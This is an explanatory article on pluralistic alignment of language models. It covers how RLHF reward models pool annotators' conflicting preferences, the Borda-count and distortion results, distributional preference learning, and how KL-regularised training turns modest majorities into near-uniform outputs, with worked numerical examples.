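# Pluralistic alignment: serving users with different response styles and preferences from one language model

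## How a language model acquires one set of preferences

AI alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and preferences. People's preferences often conflict, and pluralistic alignment is the part of alignment research that studies what a single system should do when they do. Most of this research concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model serves a very large and varied public.

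Much of the conflict between users' preferences is over ordinary things. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two replies to a user who wants to sleep better. One is a single sentence advising the user to go to bed at the same time each night, avoid late caffeine, and keep the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, some daily habits, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem lasts. Both give sensible advice, but a user lying awake with a phone at midnight probably wants the short reply, while one who has slept badly for months may want the long one. This raises the question of whether one model can serve both users, and whether it should.

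The two replies differ mostly in response style, meaning an answer's length, tone, format, directness and technical depth, as distinct from what it claims. Users can disagree about tone as well as length. In another of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day, and the reply is either a brisk instruction to practise and stop overthinking or some sympathy followed by a short plan. Researchers use the term preference heterogeneity for stable differences between users in which answer to the same prompt they prefer. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 dissertation from the University of Washington, points out that preferences also vary within individuals, and that most earlier alignment work assumed they didn't vary either within or between individuals.

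Design decisions made in training determine how a model handles such matters. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that users include students, professionals drafting reports, people looking for emotional support and non-native speakers, and that most of them have almost no influence on the design.

### From comparisons to a reward

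Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web text, including a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

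Much of that further training has traditionally been reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released in 2022, and has three steps. First, developers teach the model the question-and-answer format from roughly 10,000 examples. Next, they collect human judgements of its answers and fit a reward model to those judgements, which took 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts.

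For each judgement, an annotator, usually a paid worker, compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly keep only the choice for training. The chosen answer may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

A reward model gives a prompt and an answer a score meant to predict these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two answers, $r$ for the score, and $y \succ y'$ for "the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$". Then

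$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The formula assumes that each answer has a positive strength $p$ and beats a rival of strength $p'$ with probability $p/(p+p')$. Substituting $p = e^{r}$ gives the expression above. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction.

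Training fits the scores by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$ over the recorded comparisons, where $y^{+}$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^{-}$ is the one they rejected. The term for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the current scores get wrong. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

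The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who made the comparison. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the one-sentence sleep advice over the long plan. A lead of about 0.4 points for the short answer fits that result, but it would fit equally well if every annotator were undecided and picked the short answer six times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where the conflicts are real, they argue, fitting a reward aggregates preferences much as a voting rule does, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. A pooled reward is a single reward fitted to many users' comparisons without a record of who made them, so it loses the information about who wanted what.

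### Optimising against the reward

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model to produce answers that it scores highly. For this purpose the language model is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability of each possible answer given the prompt. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

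The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, taken over answers the new model produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different.

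Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences. Too much optimisation against it produces answers that score well for bad reasons, such as padding, and can damage abilities the model had at the start. The penalty's weight is $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. Halpern and colleagues write the weight as $1/\beta$, so in their paper a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

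The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states in one line:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.25$, about 55 times as often. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the formula is a fair guide to its effect. It also explains why a slight error in the reward can cause a large shift in behaviour, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

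Developers have moved beyond the three-step recipe but kept its objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, while implicitly optimising the same penalised reward. Language models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, though the mix of human and model comparisons behind leading models is not public. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can confirm the result without relying on anyone's preferences. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of this larger process, but says it still largely governs style and preferences that are hard to quantify. On his account, then, the step that fits one reward to everybody also largely determines the length and warmth of an answer.

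A reward model can also steer answers without any change to the language model. Best-of-N generates $N$ answers to a prompt, called the candidate set, and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If the language model then generates one more answer for comparison, all $N+1$ come from the same source and, ties aside, are equally likely to score highest. The selected answer therefore beats the extra one with probability $N/(N+1)$. This win rate is 80% for four candidates and 94% for sixteen. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper bound on the win rate for every $N$ and every prompt.

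"Winning" here means getting a higher score from the reward model, and a user may judge the responses differently. With a pooled reward, best-of-N picks the same candidate from a given set for every user. The choice could differ between users if the reward were per-user, written $r_u(x,y)$ for user $u$.

### One set of weights, many behaviours

"One model" can mean a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes, or a single behaviour, with the same manner of answer for everybody. The same weights can easily produce different behaviours depending on the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model processes before the user's message. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to reply in the style of a pirate; without that instruction, the same weights produce ordinary prose. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*,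 a survey of 70 works, call this sort of conditioning the lightest intervention available because it changes the model's input but not its parameters.

In the notation above, the instruction is part of $x$, so a pooled reward can favour a short answer when the user asks for one and a long answer when the user asks for that. But if two users who want different things type the same words, and nothing else in $x$ distinguishes them, $r(x,y)$ ranks the answers the same way for both. RLHF therefore leaves the model able to behave in more than one way, but with a single default. Users whose taste differs from that default have to say so, or the system has to find out.

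### Three forms of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap paper whose vocabulary much of the field has since adopted, defines three ways a system could take disagreement into account. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access.

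Under Overton pluralism, a model should answer a question $x$ with the whole set $W(x)$ of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The model would lay out all three positions on car-free streets. Somebody has to decide which answers belong in the set, and a careless decision produces false balance, in which the model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

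Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a specified perspective, preference or style. The model receives an attribute $a$ along with the question $x$, and its answer $M(x,a)$ should follow from that attribute. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would answer the streets question on that basis throughout. A change in the answer is not enough to show that the model has adopted the attribute faithfully, since a model given the name of a social group may produce a caricature of the group. Developers also have to decide which attributes to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues mention hate speech as one that developers may want to exclude.

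Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a specified population gives it. Over many runs, the model would favour broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and keeping present access 20%. This is useful for simulating a survey, but less useful to a person who asks once and gets one view drawn at random. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency, unless developers first exclude them.

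The three kinds of pluralism can conflict, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and they suit different questions. Steerable pluralism suits response style best. An Overton answer to the sleep question would contain both the short version and the long one, so it would be long and do little for a user who wanted one sentence. A distributional model would give short and long replies in the right overall proportions, regardless of who asked.

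### Personalisation and representation

Personalisation adapts answers to one individual, using stated settings, past behaviour or feedback. It resembles an extreme form of pluralism, and the two share most of their tools, including user profiles, prompts and reward models. Wu and Bodhwani treat them as overlapping research areas with different standards of success. Personalisation succeeds if the answer suits the individual user, whereas anyone claiming that a system is pluralistic has to name a population and show that the system represents the variation within it.

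Accurate predictions for one user are weak evidence that a system represents the preferences of a population. Suppose a system correctly predicts fifty times in a row that a particular user will choose the shorter answer. A system that predicts "shorter" for everybody would have the same record, so the record gives no information about people who like detail. Establishing that the system represents the population requires checking its predictions for the other users too.

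The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model can predict the overall result correctly and still be badly wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% of people say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that has the groups backwards still correctly predicts 50% overall.

### A running example

This invented example is small to keep the later arithmetic simple. One prompt has three possible answers. A is brief, B is detailed, and C is a compromise of medium length. There are two types of user, and the table shows the value each type gets from each answer.

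| Answer | Type 1 users (60%) | Type 2 users (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 1 | 0 |
| B (detailed) | 0 | 1 |
| C (compromise) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Type 1 users rank the answers A, C, B, and type 2 users rank them B, C, A. Both types value C, their second choice, at 70% of their first choice.

Averaging these numbers assumes that utilities can be compared between people, so that 0.7 means the same amount of satisfaction for both types. The example stipulates a common scale from 0 to 1, but rankings cannot establish one. If every number in the Type 2 column were doubled, each Type 2 user would still rank B above C above A, yet the population averages for B and C would rise while the average for A stayed the same. Lambert mentions assuming comparability as one way to challenge the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, which show that no method of combining preferences can meet every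 fairness criterion at once. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the values people report may not be on a common scale.

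## What is lost when comparisons from different users are pooled

A pooled reward gives each answer a single score even when users disagree about it, so fitting the reward means combining their conflicting preferences by some rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that influences a comparison but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others.

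### Why the fit follows Borda count

Take one prompt, and let $p(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, one pair contributes this much to the training loss:

$$-p(y,y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)-p(y',y)\log\sigma\big(r(y')-r(y)\big).$$

Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes this quantity at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))-p(y,y')$, which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. At the best fit, these rates sum to zero over all of $y$'s rivals, so

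$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}p(y,y').$$

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total win rate, though they may get the win rates of individual pairs wrong. To see that they also rank the answers by total win rate, let $G(t)=\sum_{y'}\sigma(t-r(y'))$, where $y'$ runs over all the answers. For any answer $y$, the term with $y'=y$ in $G(r(y))$ is $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so $G(r(y))$ equals $y$'s total win rate plus one half. Since $G$ is increasing and is the same function for every answer, a higher total win rate means a higher score.

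The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. If one answer wins all its comparisons, the score that best fits the data is infinite. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing their order. The theorem determines only the order of the scores, not the distances between them. A real reward model is trained on few of the possible pairs and has to generalise from other prompts, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order.

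Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Every user values an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the users value an answer at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. Mean utility rises along the whole range, but the win rate falls sharply at 0.8. Answer 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons, while answer 0.9 wins only about half. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates.

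### The pooled and averaged solutions of the running example

Suppose the users in the running example choose without error, and each pair comes up equally often. The 60% who are type 1 rank the answers A, C, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons, so its win rates sum to 1.2. C beats A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, for a sum of 1.0. B beats each of the other answers 40% of the time, for a sum of 0.8.

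| Answer | Total win rate | Fitted score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| C (compromise) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B (detailed) | 0.8 | −0.27 | 0.4 |

The pooled reward ranks A first, but the averaged reward, which is the mean of users' own utilities, ranks C first. A is the favourite answer of 60% of users and worth nothing to the other 40%, whereas C has a utility of 0.7 for everyone.

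The two rankings differ because Borda count uses only each answer's place in a user's ranking. The totals above are those of an election in which every voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. C is worth 0.7 to a type 1 user, but it counts as exactly halfway between A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an answer's Borda count more generally as the average, over users, of its percentile among that user's valuations of all the answers. If those valuations roughly follow a bell curve, very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a mean.

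The paper's example is a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the pooled reward gives that information a lower score. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but badly hurts students who need the grant. The paper also acknowledges that giving full weight to intense preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

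Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. If the type 2 users falsely report that they prefer C to B, C wins every comparison with B and its total rises to 1.4, which puts it ahead of A. These users then get an answer worth 0.7 to them instead of one worth nothing.

Pooling doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as mean utility if users' deviations from the mean are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each answer. These conditions describe random error fairly well but differences in taste poorly. In the running example, the users who value A more than average are the same ones who value B less than average, and nobody deviates from the average on C.

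### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Pooling discards who holds each preference, how strongly they hold it, and whether a near-tie means indifference or a sharp split.

Without user identities, the comparisons in the running example could equally have come from a different population, in which one fifth of users rank the answers A, C, B and the other four fifths are spread evenly over all six possible orders. In this population too, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each 60% of the time. But 27% of these users like the compromise best, whereas nobody in the original population does. A developer who wanted to offer two or three versions of the model would need to know which population was the real one, and couldn't learn this from the pooled data.

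Comparisons don't show how strongly users prefer one answer to another, even when everyone's ranking is known. If C's value drops from 0.7 to 0.5 for both types, nobody's ranking changes and every comparison comes out as before, but C's mean utility falls to 0.5 and A becomes the best answer on average. No method that receives only these choices can identify the best average answer in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result and warn developers against treating learned rewards as expected utilities. The strength ratings that some annotation interfaces collect could supply part of the missing information.

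Near-ties, such as the 60–40 split over the sleep advice, are also ambiguous. Users may be indifferent, in which case either answer will do, or sharply divided, in which case any single answer fails a large share of them.

### Keeping the spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues its title, tries to recover some of this from the same anonymous comparisons. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is a normal curve with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$, and the loss when $y$ beats $y'$ is

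$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

A single tied pair can't show whether users are indifferent or divided, because the loss is the same for any spread when the two answers' mean scores are equal. Comparisons with other answers can help distinguish the two cases. An answer that everybody finds middling loses to strong rivals and beats weak ones, while an answer that users either love or hate wins about half the time against both, which fits a wide spread. The spread is meant to capture differences in hidden context, so it need not shrink to zero as more data are collected.

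For the main experiment, the researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The training data did not indicate which standard applied to each comparison. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model that would normally refuse. Each prompt was paired with one safe answer and one harmful answer, and the jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

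| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

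Learning a distribution alone led to a higher jailbreak rate than the standard model. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution and so penalises answers on which the two standards conflict. The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. In the normal-curve version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

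This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict between two labelling instructions, but weaker evidence that it can detect differences between people, which may be subtler and more numerous. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that the usual estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over individual comparisons, cannot reliably recover the variance of users' reward differences from anonymous data. The reported spread must therefore depend partly on built-in assumptions, such as treating a user's scores for two answers as independent. In the running example the scores are strongly dependent, since whoever gives A a 1 gives B a 0. Even a correct spread would show only that users disagree about an answer, not which users would want it.

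### How much utility pooling can cost

So far, the users in the running example have never made a mistake. Real users sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when they care little about the difference. Their mistakes therefore carry some information about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much of the lost utility this information can restore. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that user $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$. A larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. (They call this number $\beta$, which is used above for the weight of the training penalty.) If people pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6.

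At that value, the total win rates in the running example become 1.16 for C, 1.09 for A and 0.74 for B, so the pooled reward now ranks the compromise first, as mean utility does. At $\kappa=10$, where users rarely make mistakes, A ranks first again, with 1.17 to C's 1.05. Pooling can therefore give a worse ranking when users are consistent than when they are somewhat erratic.

Distortion measures the worst case. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that users get from policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that a training method produces from unlimited comparisons. Then

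$$\text{distortion}=\sup\frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)},$$

where the supremum runs over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the achievable average utility. When training has to keep the model close to a reference model, the best policy in the numerator must stay within the same distance, and the supremum also covers every reference model and every limit on that distance.

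Gölz and colleagues show that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is about 2.34 at $\kappa=4.6$ and close to $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$. Their proof uses a small minority for whom one special answer is worth 1 and everything else nothing. To the majority, the special answer is worth nothing and every other answer is worth a tiny amount, say 0.01. With a minority of about 2.3%, every comparison is an even split. The special answer then gives 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the data contain no sign of which answer it is. The underlying problem is that the sigmoid flattens out: a utility gap a hundred times larger moves the choice probability by much less than a hundred times as much.

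Nash learning, which trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons against other policies instead of to maximize a score, achieves this bound exactly. The guarantee holds for every population in the model, every way of sampling pairs, and every limit on distance from the reference model. Without such a limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at most $D(\kappa)^2$, about 5.5 at $\kappa=4.6$, and at least roughly $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, which is twice the best possible. The upper bound requires developers to draw the two answers in each pair independently from the same distribution.

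Their guarantee becomes much worse when training has to stay near the reference model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$. The proof uses an example with three answers. Most users love the first, value the second slightly and get nothing from the third, while a tiny minority wants only the third. Nearly all the comparisons involve the first answer. Because of the minority's votes, the third answer beats the first slightly more often than the second does, so the reward ranks the third above the second. If the reference model almost never produces the first answer, the choice is between the other two, and training favours the third, which almost nobody wants. If developers also choose the two answers in a pair in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

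These results cover a single prompt and the worst population an adversary could construct, and typical losses may be far smaller. The exponential case also requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared answers match the reference model's. They point out that, for the same reason, the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes, may not be the most useful on average.

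### A population is not one large user

Even if every user fits the Bradley–Terry model, the population usually doesn't. For a single Bradley–Terry user, the chance that A beats C, C beats B and B beats A in three separate comparisons equals the chance of the reverse cycle, because the scores cancel. Shirali and colleagues show that a mixture of users can break this equality. In the running example with $\kappa=4.6$, multiplying the population's three win probabilities gives 0.131 for one cycle and 0.104 for the other, though the two products are equal within each type. No set of three scores can therefore reproduce the population's choices, however much data is collected.

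The fit then has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, depending on how often each pair appears. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. One type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The first two answers are almost tied head to head, so their order in the fit depends on how often each beats the third. When the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the first answer overtakes the second, even though the second has the higher mean utility.

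To see how common such reversals might be, the researchers took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and treated political leanings as user types. They inferred each group's rewards from how often it chose each option. Changing which alternatives came up for comparison could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. One question asked about buying an electric car, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count put the third option first although no group ranked it first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Pooling therefore promoted a compromise over the option with the best average, the opposite of what happened in the noiseless running example. Pooling seems to have no general tendency for or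 against middling answers.

If pooled comparisons are a poor basis for a single ranking, developers need another way to combine users' rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that only a weighted sum is well defined. Choices depend only on differences between rewards, so even perfect data leave an unknown constant in each user's rewards, and a sensible aggregate shouldn't depend on that constant. In the running example, a rule that picks the best answer for the worst-off type selects C. Adding 1 to all of type 2 users' rewards doesn't change their choices, but the rule then selects A. The average rises by 0.4 for every answer, so its ranking stays the same.

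Equal weights are the natural choice, though the paper allows for the possibility that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. The argument also has the problem of comparing different people's utilities. When rewards are inferred from choices, their scale depends on how consistently a person chooses, so a more consistent annotator counts as having stronger preferences, which may or may not be true.

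This average cannot be learned from anonymous data. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person is enough to estimate how much users vary and to correct DPO approximately. If every user type labels every pair, an exact method exists, but it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any exact method that trains the model directly provably has to discard the pairs on which types disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward for each type and average them, which takes more training and storage.

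A test on answer length suggests that the practical gain from training on unanimous labels can be modest. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium texts, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For models trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The test did not measure how well the average reward suited each type.

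### Keeping raters' disagreements

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training. Each answer had about three raters, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases, counting any difference on the five-point scale, even between a 4 and a 5.

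The researchers trained seven models on five versions of the toxicity data. One version kept every rating, and the others used the majority vote, only the unanimous cases, the first rater's answer, or the rounded average. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. For example, if majority voting had lowered a toxicity score by 10 points, keeping every rating would have lowered it by about 15. In a separate experiment, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than binary ratings did, which fits the idea that the strength of a rating is useful information.

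A plausible explanation is that majority voting discards the minority's warnings. If two raters see nothing wrong with an answer and the third finds it toxic, the answer is labeled acceptable. But voting also shrinks the dataset from 5,475 toxicity ratings to at most one label for each of 1,761 answers, so part of the gain could come from having more examples.

The toxicity measure can show whether a model produces less of what it counts as toxic, but not whether the model represents the people who disagreed or whether any of them prefers its answers. A model that became bland or evasive for everyone might also score well. People also agree that less toxicity is better, but for most matters of response style, such as length or warmth, there is no reason to think that one direction is better for the whole population. The study supports keeping disagreement in the data, but each resulting model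 still has one default for all users.

### The case for pooling

When users largely agree, pooling their comparisons reduces noise efficiently. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer but each annotator identifies it only 70% of the time. The majority of five annotators is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. Learning a separate reward for each person would leave far fewer comparisons to average out the same noise. Users probably agree on many of the judgements that go into a reward model, such as whether an answer addresses the question or contains an obvious mistake.

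Splitting the data by demographic group is not an easy improvement. Ali and colleagues found differences between groups; men, for instance, rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. But agreement within groups was low. The groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A reward fitted only to women's ratings would still pool people who disagree.

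Pooling also requires no personal data. A developer can collect one comparison from each of many people without recording who they are, while a per-user reward requires a history of each person's choices. However, improving on pooling can require giving up only a little privacy. The approximate correction that Shirali and colleagues propose depends on linking two comparisons to the same person, which a random identifier can do without a name or a profile.

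## Why training makes the answers more alike

A pooled reward doesn't record which users preferred which answer, but it partly reflects how closely they were divided. Two answers' scores are closer together when users split 60–40 than when they split 95–5. Training the language model against the reward erases most of the difference between these cases, because even a small lead in score makes the model give the higher-scoring answer far more often.

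### How a modest majority becomes near-uniform output

Take answers A (brief) and B (detailed) from the running example and leave out the compromise. If 60% of users choose A, the Bradley–Terry fit sets the gap between the two scores at $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The optimum of the training objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after training

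$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta=0.1$. The ratio of A to B is then $1.5^{10}$, about 57.7, and the trained model gives A 98.3% of the time. A user who wants the detailed answer, B, would have to generate about 59 responses on average to see it. If the model had kept the 60–40 proportions, the average would be 2.5.

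Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. The trained model gives answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises those shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table uses their formula to show how often the trained model gives A for three populations, again with equal reference probabilities.

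| $\beta$ | 55% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

An exact tie stays a tie, but at $\beta=0.01$ even a 52–48 split among annotators leads the model to give the preferred answer 99.97% of the time. This may be one reason models overuse particular words. If annotators only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the model can still end up using it nearly every time.

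Minority users still do badly when the compromise answer, C, is added back in. With the pooled scores from the running example, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the trained model gives A 93% of the time, C 6% and B 0.4%. Training raises the expected utility of type 1 users from 0.57 to 0.98 and lowers that of type 2 users, the minority, from 0.57 to 0.05. The population average rises only from 0.57 to 0.61.

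These figures describe the exact optimum, and real training stops short of it. Amplification is useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If everyone really prefers A and 40% of the clicks were careless, a model that gives A 98.3% of the time serves people better than one that gives it 60% of the time. Anonymous comparisons can't show whether raters disagreed by mistake or because they have different preferences.

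### Separating variety from the pull towards the reference model

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the collapse. This is slightly misleading, since with no penalty at all the best policy would be to give A every time. The trouble is that the penalty does two jobs with one weight:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta H(\pi).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Subtracting the penalty from the reward therefore encourages variety and discourages such answers, with equal weight on each. A developer who lowers $\beta$ so that the model can learn new behaviour also weakens the incentive to stay varied.

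Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two terms separate weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For two answers, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers the standard objective. Setting $\alpha=1$ leaves $p$ unchanged, so the model gives answers in the proportions in which people prefer them, apart from the remaining influence of the reference model.

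The benefit of two weights is clearest when the reference model strongly favors one answer. Suppose it gives the brief answer only 10% of the time, although 60% of users prefer it.

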